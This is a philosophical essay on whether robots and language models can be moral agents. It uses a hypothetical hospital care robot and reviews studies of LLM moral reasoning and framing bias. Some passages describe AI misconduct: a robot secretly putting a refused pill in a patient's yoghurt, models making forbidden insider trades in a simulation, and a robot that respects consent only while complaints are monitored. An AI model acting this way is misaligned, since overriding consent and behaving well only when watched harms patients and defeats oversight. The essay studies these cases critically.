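5. give the right explanation when it knows only that giving the dose would be wrong;
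6. give the right explanation when it knows only that taking the blood would be wrong.

A robot could pass most of these tests with one memorised explanation about drugs. The blood test makes this harder, and a less similar case would make it harder still, such as a patient who nods when the robot offers the pill but plainly hasn't understood the question.

Neither list covers in much detail what to do when moral considerations conflict, which is the main difficulty with the skipped dose. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, include this when they define moral reasoning as the ability to identify morally relevant facts, turn them into moral considerations, weigh these against each other, and recommend a reasonable action that fits the result. A robot that listed the patient's pain, her drowsiness and her right to refuse, and then picked one at random, would have only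 the first two of these four abilities.

### A robot that simulates and a program that argues

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues built a robot that works out what to do without using words. As he explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the robot has a "consequence engine", an internal simulation that predicts the results of each possible next action. The robot then uses hard-coded rules to choose the action that minimises harm.

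The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper told Winfield that his robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of actions, even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. Winfield thinks the robot reasons about ethics and is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. But he also calls it an "ethical zombie", because it has to follow its rules and can't justify what it does.

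A care robot with a consequence engine could simulate a night with and without the dose and compare the pain. The patient's refusal would affect the robot's choice only if it changed the predicted harm or if someone had added a rule about refusals. The robot might be able to draw the conclusions on Hills's list, but it couldn't follow or give any of the explanations.

It is also unclear whether predicting harm is moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan would count even a very simple machine as an artificial moral agent. Their example is a self-driving car that, when it can't avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because it is programmed to treat maximising happiness as right. But a car that counted traffic cones to save on repairs could do the same calculation. The difference is why the programmers wanted the car to count pedestrians. Prediction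 is an important part of moral reasoning, but a reasoner also needs some grasp of why the harm matters.

Language models have nearly the opposite strengths. They can follow an explanation, rephrase it, and argue for a conclusion about a case that someone describes. Finding out what produced the conclusion is much harder, which is why Brophy settles for sound confabulation. MedEthEx was easier to check because it applied four principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice) through steps that a person could follow. Winfield's robot couldn't tell the nurse why it withheld a dose, but an engineer could find out from its rules and simulations. A language model could give the nurse an excellent explanation that the engineer might be unable to confirm.

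### What people think of the answers

In a moral Turing test, people try to distinguish a machine's moral discourse from a human's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed this test and a comparative version, which the machine passes if judges think its answers are at least as moral as the human's.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Five acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best answer from 68 philosophy undergraduates.

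The participants first compared the passages without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, and agreed with those passages more often. Ratings of compassion did not differ significantly. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which one. About 80% of the participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Its passages were somewhat longer, and many participants mentioned length and word choice as clues. The researchers suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's answers may also have helped participants identify them.

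These were mostly clear cases of the kind Himma has in mind, and explaining why an act is wrong is one of Hills's six abilities. But the participants judged how good the explanations seemed, and people can be wrong about this. Aharoni and colleagues worry that readers may accept bad moral advice because it is persuasive.

Danica Dillion and colleagues later compared a language model with an expert ethicist and found that people perceived their moral expertise as comparable (*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, 2025). The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that people in recent studies preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. An expert is a harder comparison than undergraduates, but these studies still measure perceived expertise. If patients preferred the care robot's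 explanations to a doctor's, the hospital would learn that the robot was convincing, which might be a reason to supervise it more closely.

### Marking the reasoning

Other researchers have tried to assess the reasoning itself. *Position* (2026) argues that most tests check whether models share human values, and few check whether they can identify and correctly apply moral principles, as Himma requires. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) describe *MoReBench*, a test that examines a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Professional philosophers wrote marking schemes for 1,000 moral dilemmas, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. Even strong models met only about 60–75% of the criteria.

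Zhu and Lazar think this result is too pessimistic. An essay can be good without mentioning every relevant consideration, so they instead asked the models to write marking schemes, as the philosophers had. They measured how much of the philosophers' schemes the models' schemes captured in 100 cases.

| Model | Essay score (%) | Share of the philosophers' scheme captured (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
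| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average essay score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

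The results are good evidence that models can list the considerations philosophers find relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Two of the small models wrote much worse essays than Gemini 2.5 Pro but beat it at capturing the philosophers' schemes, so producing a good list may not take much skill. GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reviewed them, were both among the models whose scores rose. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that no humans wrote essays for comparison, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

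Using a model to grade the answers is a further problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model can grade moral reasoning reliably only if it already has the capacity being tested. The paper proposes checking instead whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after a morally irrelevant change, so that nobody has to decide whether each answer is correct.

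Models often do badly when researchers make such changes. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports that, in dilemmas about self-driving cars, very small changes to the labels in the question altered which values some older models seemed to prefer. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly unambiguous cases. If the care robot respected fewer refusals after a patient told it a sad story about her cat, the hospital would have good reason not to trust its reasoning about refusals.

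Stability isn't enough, though. A robot with one fixed rule against giving refused doses would be perfectly stable, and wouldn't be reasoning at all.

### What good answers leave unproved

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral argument. When it explains well why a patient may refuse a drug, it may be reasoning about her or reproducing what people usually write about such patients. Julia Haas and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* road-map for evaluating moral competence in language models, call this the facsimile problem. May, a co-author, distinguishes moral performance (producing morally appropriate outputs) from moral competence (producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations).

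According to UAB Reporter, the road-map proposes testing models with questions that can't have been in their training data, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. It also proposes varying the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a brief answer instead of choosing from a list. Finally, it proposes varying both relevant facts, such as whether a man is lying to his wife about a surprise party, and irrelevant ones, such as whether he does it on a Monday or a Tuesday.

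The road-map also identifies a problem of pluralism, which no test can solve. May and his co-authors stress that moral norms differ between cultures. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, locate the problem within the model, which can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. The care robot might respect a refusal one night because patients have rights, and override a similar refusal the next night because pain is bad. Even if it could defend each decision well, patients would not know what to expect from it.

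Even a model that passed all these tests might not notice a moral problem by itself. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, criticise existing tests for relying on prepackaged moral scenarios. On the ward, nobody tells the robot that the patient is lucid and has refused her medication. She may just turn her head away while the television is on and the man in the next bed is asking for water. The robot also has to act on its conclusion, and a written answer doesn't test whether it can.

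The road-map argues that showing moral competence is likely to be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. If this is right, even someone who judges machines by what they do, as Brophy does, has a reason to look for competence.

May doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, although he thinks future ones might. Zhu and Lazar are more optimistic about the models' reasoning, but they accept their results don't settle whether the models judge for the right sort of reasons.

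### Can moral judgement be programmed?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that no robot could have moral judgement, however well it did on tests. According to Semler, they think that morality can't be codified and that moral deliberation therefore can't be programmed.

The claim that morality isn't codifiable is plausible if it means that nobody can write down a complete set of moral rules. Suppose the hospital starts with a rule against giving a dose after a refusal. The rule soon needs an exception for delirious patients, and then an exception to the exception for patients who refused the drug in writing while they were well. Then a patient arrives who wrote her refusal years ago, about a drug with worse side effects. A good nurse can handle her case without a complete list of exceptions.

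A robot may be able to reason morally even if nobody can write down the rules, because programmers can train a network on many examples of moral judgements instead of giving it a theory. Formosa and Ryan point out that people also struggle to explain how to play Go like an expert, yet machines have learned to play that well. Semler similarly says that her imaginary moral agent needn't follow a rulebook and could deliberate much as humans do.

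If a trained network judged well, one could say that someone had codified morality, since the network is still a program, but only by changing what "codifiable" means. Nurses can't state complete rules for good judgement, but their brains produce it, so the lack of such rules doesn't show that no physical process could. To rule out learning machines, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would need to show that good moral judgement isn't computable at all, which is a much stronger claim than that no one can state complete rules for it.

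The comparison with Go is also limited. A machine can judge its Go moves by who wins, but there is no comparable score for how it handles a refused dose, so it has to learn from people's judgements, including their mistakes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that people will never agree on which ethical theory a machine should follow. Formosa and Ryan reply that people agree about a lot without sharing a theory, and that medicine already has widely accepted principles. Their reply helps with clear cases, but less with the half-asleep patient, where two good nurses might disagree.

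*Limitations of Computational Morality* extends the doubts to all kinds of machines, including neural networks. It argues that we can't tell whether AI could improve us morally until we have a clear account of what moral competence is. Anyone who trains a robot faces the same difficulty. This is a reason for the hospital to be careful about what it counts as success, but it doesn't show that success is impossible.

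### Does a moral agent have to reason?

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), discusses someone who does the right thing even though his moral reasoning leads him to think it is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this wrongs Jim's owner, because he sees Jim as the owner's property. After thinking it over, Huck decides to turn Jim in. But when he meets two men who are looking for runaways, he can't go through with it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong.

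Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. While travelling with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a fellow human being, and this moves him to help, although he couldn't state it as a moral reason. Since Jim's humanity really is a reason to help him, Huck acts for the right reason and against his own deliberation. He lacks the understanding that Hills describes, because he doesn't even believe that helping Jim is right.

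If Arpaly is right, moral reasoning isn't necessary for every praiseworthy act, but it could still be necessary for being a moral agent. Semler notes that Arpaly is concerned with the praise people deserve for particular actions, not with which entities can deserve praise at all. Huck has moral concepts and can reason with them, but he reasons badly in this case because the people who raised him taught him that slavery was acceptable.

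Gudmunsen poses a more serious challenge by imagining a person whose sympathy leads to the right responses without any grasp of moral concepts. If this person is a moral agent, then reliable sensitivity to moral reasons is enough, and moral reasoning is only one way to achieve it. But people who think moral agents need moral concepts will deny that this person is one, and would say the same of a robot with the same abilities.

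The care robot should therefore be able to reason morally, but it shouldn't have to do so before every act. It should catch a falling patient without deliberating first, as a nurse would.

Refused doses are different. A robot like Huck would withhold the dose because it is sensitive to the patient's refusal, but when the nurse asked about it, the robot would argue that it should have given the patient the drug. If the hospital trusted that argument, it might retrain the robot to act on it and make the robot worse. If the hospital trusted the robot's conduct instead, a nurse who disagreed with the robot's next decision couldn't find out why the robot had made it.

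## Why choose responsiveness, and responsiveness to what?

A robot can also reason better than it acts, the reverse of Huck's case. Suppose the care robot runs two programs, a timer that releases each dose on schedule and a language model that writes notes for the nurses. One night the model writes that the patient is lucid and has refused the drug, and that it would be wrong to override her. But the robot has already put the pill in her yoghurt, because the timer doesn't use the notes. Deleting the language model would not change any patient's treatment.

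The main argument for adding responsiveness to autonomy and moral reasoning is that even good reasoning is useless if it never changes what the robot does. The robot's conduct has to depend on its reasoning, and its reasoning has to depend on the facts about the patient. Otherwise, the robot might apply a sound conclusion about last night's patient to tonight's patient.

But "responsive" can mean several things. One is responding to events, which a robot does if it changes when something happens. Floridi and Sanders's interactivity and adaptability are both of this kind, though in adaptability the robot's rules change too. The care robot responds to events if it moves away from the bed when it hears "no", even if the word came from the television.

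It responds to moral reasons if it leaves because a lucid patient has refused the drug. The television would then make no difference.

A robot responds to blame and expectations if it changes its conduct when people resent or praise what it does. For example, it might withhold fewer doses after a nurse tells it off for withholding one. If the nurse was wrong, her complaint has made the robot worse. A robot that responds to moral reasons would treat the complaint as a sign that it may have made a mistake, and would sometimes stick to its decision.

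The argument about idle reasoning supports only responsiveness to moral reasons, not to events or to blame. The timer already responds to events, and blame can make a robot behave worse.

### Fischer and Ravizza on control

The best-known account of responsiveness to reasons is in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask what kind of control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. Suppose a nurse withholds a dose because her patient is lucid and has refused it. Unknown to her, someone has put a chip in her brain that would have made her withhold it if she had begun to change her mind. She never does, so the chip stays idle. She couldn't have given the dose, but she seems as responsible for withholding it as she would be without the chip.

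Fischer and Ravizza, who take this kind of example from Harry Frankfurt, conclude that responsibility requires guidance control, not the power to do otherwise, which they call regulative control. An agent has guidance control when the process that leads to the action, which they call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the agent's own.

To see whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine the same mechanism in situations where there is a good reason to act differently. Fischer and Ravizza set a fairly high standard for recognising such reasons. The mechanism must recognise them in a pattern that makes sense, and some of them must be moral. A nurse who saw a mild fever but not a high one as a reason to call a doctor would fail, and so would someone who recognised only reasons of self-interest.

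Their standard for acting on reasons is much lower. The mechanism only has to lead the agent to act on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one of the imagined situations. They set the standard low deliberately, because a man who drives home drunk knowing he shouldn't is still to blame. If responsibility required people to act on every good reason they recognised, nobody could be blameworthy for weakness of will.

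Alfred Mele thinks the standard is too low. He imagines Fred, whose fear of going outdoors is so strong that he misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he would leave the house if it were on fire. Fred would act on one good reason to go out, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that a fire would set off a different mechanism, but then we need a way to tell mechanisms apart, which they leave largely to intuition.

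The low standard is also wrong for the hospital, which wants to prevent bad decisions. Fischer and Ravizza want to know whom we can blame after one. A robot could meet the low standard if it recognised every delirious patient as a reason to call a nurse but called one on only one night in a thousand.

The second part of guidance control is ownership. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see that their choices affect the world, accept that others can fairly blame them for how they choose, and hold both views because of suitable evidence, such as what they learned while growing up. This helps explain why Fischer doesn't think Beth is responsible after the brainwashing. She had taken responsibility for the way she used to make decisions, but not for the one the brainwashers gave her. A robot can print "I accept responsibility", but on this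 account the words count as taking responsibility only if they express a view the robot has of itself.

### Semler's three components

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, treating them as reasons, and changing one's decision accordingly. This account has no ownership condition.

Her example is Aleks, who can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. If he sees that the injury is a moral matter, he has the first component. If he also counts it against taking the quick path, he has the second. Someone can have the second component but do badly on the first. For example, a person might know that pain is a reason not to do something but struggle to read pain in people's faces.

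The care robot could have the first two and lack the third. It might notice a patient's grimace and count it as a reason to call a nurse, but carry on because its target of finishing the round on time outweighs everything else. In her thesis, Semler compares a system whose training goals override its moral reasons to someone with a severe addiction.

She also requires a system to notice morally relevant features while doing something else. If someone asks a chatbot for code to break into a website, it should notice what the code is for, not only whether it will run. Likewise, while filling a patient's water jug, the care robot should notice that she is confused.

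Semler calls the third component regulative control, a term Fischer and Ravizza use for something they think responsibility doesn't need. Semler means that the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Taken literally, this requirement would excuse the nurse with the chip, who would have withheld the dose whatever the reasons were. Semler could avoid this by saying, as Fischer and Ravizza do, that only the process of deciding has to respond to reasons.

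### Changing one fact at a time

The hospital can test the three components together by starting with a clear case and changing one thing at a time. In the starting case, a lucid adult in moderate pain refuses a painkiller that would be safe for her. The robot withholds it, offers to come back later and tells the nurse.

| What changes | Does it matter morally? | What a responsive robot should do |
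|---|---|---|
| She is delirious with fever | yes | Call a nurse before relying on the refusal |
| She thinks the pill is a sedative | yes | Tell her what it is and ask again |
| She changes her mind and asks for it | yes | Give it to her |
| The drug prevents seizures, not pain | yes | Explain the danger and call a doctor at once, without forcing it on her |
| She has a different accent | no | The same as before |
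| The man in the next bed has just told a sad story | no | The same as before |
| A nurse asks "Should you withhold it?" instead of "Should you give it?" | no | The same as before, though its answer changes from "no" to "yes" |
| The complaints system is down tonight | no | The same as before |

A robot can fail by not changing its conduct when it should or by changing it when it shouldn't, and the hospital should count these failures separately. A robot that only followed a fixed rule never to give a dose after a refusal would pass the last four rows and fail the first four. A robot that did something different whenever anything changed might pass the first four by luck and fail the last four. Both would score 50%, so the total score wouldn't distinguish a robot that ignores every change from one that reacts to every change.

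Whether a detail matters also depends on the rest of the case. A patient's accent is irrelevant if she plainly understood the question, but it might be a sign that she didn't, in which case the robot should find an interpreter. So training the robot to ignore accents altogether would be a mistake.

The hospital must also test the same version of the robot throughout, just as Fischer and Ravizza keep the mechanism the same when they imagine different reasons. If the supplier updates the software between two trials, a change in the robot's conduct may come from the update rather than the patient's delirium.

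### Do language models follow the facts or the wording?

Researchers have tested language models mostly on changes like those in the last four rows. For the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and 285 Americans the same 22 realistic dilemmas. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and the other nine set self-interest against the good of a group. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did.

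A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias the people didn't have. The news site 404 Media gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If a model answers "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call instead, it has given you contradictory advice. The models showed both biases again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

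The fourth study looked for the source of the biases. According to Dolan, a version of the model Llama 3.1 that its developers had tuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the version without this tuning had neither. So training that should make a model behave better may also make its moral answers depend more on wording.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models on twenty dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A model may answer "no" because it rejects the proposal, or because it favours the word "no" or the last option on the list. Huang varied these separately and measured each bias on a scale where 1 is the largest possible. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the last option, or 0.91 combined. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang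 only reversed the question, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards giving the affirmative verdict, whatever the question was. Every model had at least one such bias.

Huang also found evidence that the models' underlying judgments were steadier than their yes-or-no answers. When the models rated each option on a scale instead, their ratings stayed fairly similar across equivalent wordings. The decisions they stated in their own words mostly agreed with those ratings (median correlation 0.87). If the care robot uses a language model, its designers should therefore avoid making a dose depend on one yes-or-no answer.

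This is only weak evidence that the models respond to moral reasons. They took different positions on different dilemmas, so the content of the dilemmas must have made some difference. But the dilemmas were established ones, so the models might have been repeating familiar answers. Huang also never varied the morally relevant facts, which the *Nature* road-map proposes doing.

A model can also become more consistent without becoming more responsive. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% after. But in another test, which presented conflicts from both sides, the model sided with the narrator almost as often after the training (44.0%) as before (45.3%). A care robot like this might agree with the patient that it should withhold the dose,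 then agree with her daughter that it should have given it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that four models were highly sensitive to a story's point of view, and less sensitive to minor changes in wording.

These studies concern what models say, whereas *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tested what models do in a simulation where they can trade on inside information. Four models sometimes made the forbidden trade, and how often they did so depended heavily on morally irrelevant changes in wording. Even for Qwen3 235B, which was less sensitive to wording than some others, the rate varied by 48.7 percentage points. Some other models never made the trade, but they may have recognised a well-known test.

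People aren't perfectly responsive either. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) mentions evidence that background noise and the smell of cinnamon rolls affect human moral judgements. The hospital shouldn't expect the robot to pass the last four rows every time, but it could find out how often its nurses pass them.

### Strawson and Gogoshin on blame

P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) approaches responsibility through how people react to one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson uses the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude and similar responses to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us.

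We give up resentment when we learn that the person who stepped on our hand was pushed or didn't see it. We may also give it up because the person is a small child, or too disturbed for ordinary relationships, and then we adopt what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. On this view, responsible people are those we can sensibly demand goodwill from. Unlike a patient who resents the care robot, engineers who retrain it after a bad night take the objective attitude to it.

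Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson's idea that our practices show what responsibility is, but argues that they require less than we suppose. We can't observe other people's motives. We usually ask about them only after someone has done wrong, and the answers are often rationalisations. If someone helps a stranger in order to impress bystanders, we may praise him and certainly won't blame him.

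Gogoshin argues that blame works mainly by being unpleasant. Suppose a friend has promised to help you move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. Your resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future, but it isn't what made breaking this one wrong. Gogoshin concludes that practices such as blame detect and encourage only the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms. A robot could have this capacity by design, without minding blame. On this view, it would then be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community, although it would lack moral autonomy in Kant's sense.

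Strawson's own example is a problem for this argument. The person who trod on your hand behaved the same way in both versions, so if you stop resenting him when you learn that he was pushed, you are responding to more than his behaviour. That is true even if, as Gogoshin can reply, our judgements about contempt are unreliable and we examine motives mainly when deciding on punishment.

The argument also has an odd consequence for habitual wrongdoers. Gogoshin accepts that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity to conform to them, and so aren't responsible. But we usually do blame such people, for example a man who has swindled pensioners for thirty years.

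Even if Gogoshin's argument is right, it doesn't support choosing responsiveness. People learn to conform partly because they are sensitive to blame, but Gogoshin's robots don't need this sensitivity. A robot with good enough rules for its job could qualify without ever responding to blame.

### Conforming and acting for a reason

A person can conform to a moral norm without acting for a moral reason. Semler imagines a man who decides not to tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. He does what morality requires, but not because the joke is wrong. She thinks ChatGPT is always in this position. Its developers trained it partly on people's rankings of its answers, so if people had ranked sexist answers highly, it would have given them.

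The last row of the table is a test for this. Suppose the robot respects refusals because complaints lower its score. It will seem to care about consent until the complaints system breaks down, and then it may start giving people drugs they have refused. The difference between conforming and acting for a reason can therefore show up in behaviour. But the hospital can test only for the substitutes for consent that it thinks of, and the robot may be responding to another one.

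Semler's point about rankings is less convincing than her example of the joke. When the man decides to keep quiet, he is thinking about how the women will react. A trained model doesn't have to consult anyone's rankings when it answers, because they were used earlier, to train it. A kind woman might have been cruel if her parents had rewarded cruelty, but that doesn't show she is kind for the sake of a reward. Semler replies that children learn to reflect critically on the principles they were taught, and doubts that AI systems trained on patterns and rankings can do this. Whether they can is partly an empirical question, and the studies she relies on are from 2024 and earlier.

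### Can a robot be both responsive and autonomous?

Gudmunsen argues that artificial agents normally can't be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. If this is right, requiring both properties of robots seems unworkable.

Gudmunsen's example is the Moral Decision Machine, which applies a database of human moral decisions to new situations with some discrimination. Gudmunsen thinks it responds to moral reasons in the same way humans do, but it always defers to the people whose decisions are in the database. On one view, the problem with relying on others for your moral beliefs is that it undermines your autonomy. If so, the machine isn't autonomous and can't be responsible for what it does. Gudmunsen thinks many artificial agents defer in this way, and a further problem is that their designers are often the causal source of what they do.

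Letting artificial agents evolve might solve the problem of autonomy, but it makes responsiveness harder to achieve. Gudmunsen thinks that even bees respond to some moral reasons, but not to enough to be moral agents. Humans respond to enough because they also have conceptual capacities, which no other species on Earth has evolved so far. Engineers could try to add these capacities, but this might take away the agents' autonomy.

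Whether this defeats the selection depends on the kind of autonomy the selection includes. Operational autonomy doesn't conflict with responsiveness, because the Moral Decision Machine could run all night with nobody controlling it. Deference may even be an advantage in deciding doses, since we would think well of a newly qualified nurse who followed what experienced nurses had done in similar cases.

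The conflict is more serious if autonomy means self-governance, but it may not be inevitable. The database contains no decision about tonight's patient, so the machine has to work out which similarities between her case and the old ones matter. A judge who does this with precedents isn't simply deferring. It is also hard to see how the machine could respond to moral reasons just as humans do and still always defer, because someone who always defers will follow bad advice even when the reasons against it are obvious.

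The hospital could test this by adding bad decisions to the database, such as cases in which nurses secretly gave drugs to lucid patients who had refused them. A machine that copied these decisions would be following the nurses and not the reasons. Rejecting them would be some evidence of independence, although the machine might only have detected that they were unusual. The evidence would be stronger if the machine rejected them even when they made up most of the database.

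Many humans would fail that harder test. Huck never rejected what people had taught him about slavery, but he still responded to Jim's humanity. A robot that did something similar would be both responsive and, to some extent, self-governing, so Gudmunsen's argument doesn't rule out having both. But if the selection's defenders call a robot autonomous on the grounds that nobody was controlling it, the argument does mean they can't then blame it as if it governed itself.

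The hospital would also find it hard to recognise a robot like Huck. If the robot responded to a reason that all the nurses had missed, they would probably report a fault.

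## What is lost when consciousness, feeling and intention are left out?

Suppose a nurse and the care robot, on different nights, each overlook a lucid patient's refusal and give her the drug. In the morning each admits the mistake, apologises and starts checking more carefully. But the nurse also winces when she remembers the patient's face, because she knows what it is like to be in pain and ignored. She feels guilty, and she has failed by her own standard because she had meant to respect her patients' wishes. The robot may apologise without any such experience, guilt or intention.

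Someone who lists only autonomy, moral reasoning and responsiveness treats consciousness, feeling and intention as irrelevant to whether a robot is a moral agent. Critics don't all object to the same omission. A being must be conscious to feel guilt or sympathy, but it might be conscious and never feel either. Intentions may not require consciousness.

### Moral zombies

Véliz adapts the philosophers' zombie to morality. Like humans, her moral zombies give to charity, protect vulnerable people, and insult and betray others, but they never feel pain, sympathy or remorse. She accepts that they could do good and harm, as a hurricane can do harm. But she thinks they couldn't be moral agents because they lack sentience, by which she means at least the capacity for pleasure and pain.

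Véliz argues that without sentience there is neither accountability nor autonomy. Accountable people let other people's moral claims guide what they do, and she thinks this takes some sense of what being harmed feels like. A nurse who considers holding a patient down imagines the patient's fear, and her own stomach tightens. She needn't have felt exactly the same thing. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Autonomous people pursue their own idea of what is good, and they couldn't form one without experiencing some things as pleasant or satisfying. "Entities that do not feel cannot value", Véliz writes, and she thinks beings without values can't act for moral reasons. If you tell a zombie that it is standing on your foot and hurting you, it will step off, but she doubts that it does so for the reason you gave.

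Much of her evidence concerns existing algorithms. You can't persuade one to change its goal by giving it good reasons, and a chess program never decides that chess is frivolous and switches itself off. But a zombie behaves exactly as a human would, so a zombie nurse could listen to reasons and resign from a cruel hospital. Since the zombie lacks sentience too, lack of sentience can't fully explain why the chess program can't change its goal.

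In the case of zombies, Véliz has to rely on the claim that a goal isn't your own unless you can feel that you approve of it. This fits her broadly Humean view that beliefs can't move us to act morally without passions. But as Semler points out, the Humean account of desire popular today defines a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it is felt. A zombie could have such desires. Someone who thinks real desires must be felt will call these imitations, but then the zombie example only restates the disagreement.

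Himma starts from the fact that people praise and censure moral agents. He thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that isn't conscious, however sophisticated its computing, because these responses make sense only for beings that can experience states like pride and shame. On his view, it would be irrational for a nurse to scold the care robot if it feels nothing.

One purpose of censure is to make wrongdoers ashamed, and censuring the robot wouldn't do that. But people also censure the dead, who can't feel shame. An inquiry can blame a doctor who died last year for falsifying his patients' records. Himma could answer that the doctor was capable of shame when he falsified them. But then the capacity for shame must matter for some reason other than the effect of censure on him now, and that reason isn't obvious. Semler accepts that praise meant to make an agent happy is out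 of place if the agent can't be happy, but thinks the agent may still have done something praiseworthy.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, agree with Véliz but emphasise self-awareness. They think responsible agents must be aware of their capacity to decide and understand it as their own. Humans have this "feeling of freedom", even if outside causes shape everything they do.

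However, Verdicchio and Perin equate self-consciousness with sentience, and a being could have one without the other. A mouse can presumably feel pain without regarding any decision as its own. A robot that felt nothing could keep track of which decisions it had made and which a nurse had made, and change its methods only after its own mistakes. They would say that this isn't self-awareness because the robot doesn't experience the decisions as its own, but then they need to argue that the experience matters as well as the record-keeping.

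### A robot with everything except consciousness

Semler imagines computer scientists asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. Their technology can give the robot many sophisticated capacities, but not consciousness. She argues that the robot could have each of the four capacities she considers necessary for moral agency.

A robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions to act intentionally, but these states don't have to be felt. Kaitlyn relies on her belief that Switzerland is a country when she takes her passport to Zurich, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting it. When Ambre raises her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but her intention to raise it doesn't feel like anything.

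All three examples involve conscious people, so they show only that a conscious person can have a particular belief or desire without feeling it, not that something could have beliefs and desires without ever being conscious. Similarly, a football match can continue if any one player leaves, but not if they all do. Semler has better support for this step in the leading theories of belief, which define a belief by what it represents, by the pattern of behaviour it helps to explain, or by its causes and effects, without referring to experience.

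Her second capacity is having moral concepts. Someone can know that sandpaper is rough without having touched it, or know what it is to break a promise without having broken one. Pain is a harder case because how it feels seems central to what it is. But Semler distinguishes between the concept of pain we apply to ourselves and the one we apply to other people. The care robot could have the latter concept. It could know that patients want pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and that a patient who reports eight out of ten will probably not sleep. It wouldn't know what that pain feels like, but she thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations.

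The robot could also respond to moral reasons, since it could learn that a patient is in pain from her words or brain activity without sharing the pain. Critics say that an agent has to feel moved by a reason. Semler answers that people sometimes decide well when they feel unmoved, or when their feelings favor the wrong choice. She cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who claims that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel neither fear nor frustration. Even if he is right, that shows only that feelings can interfere with good conduct. A locked drug drawer also feels no frustration, but that doesn't make it a moral agent.

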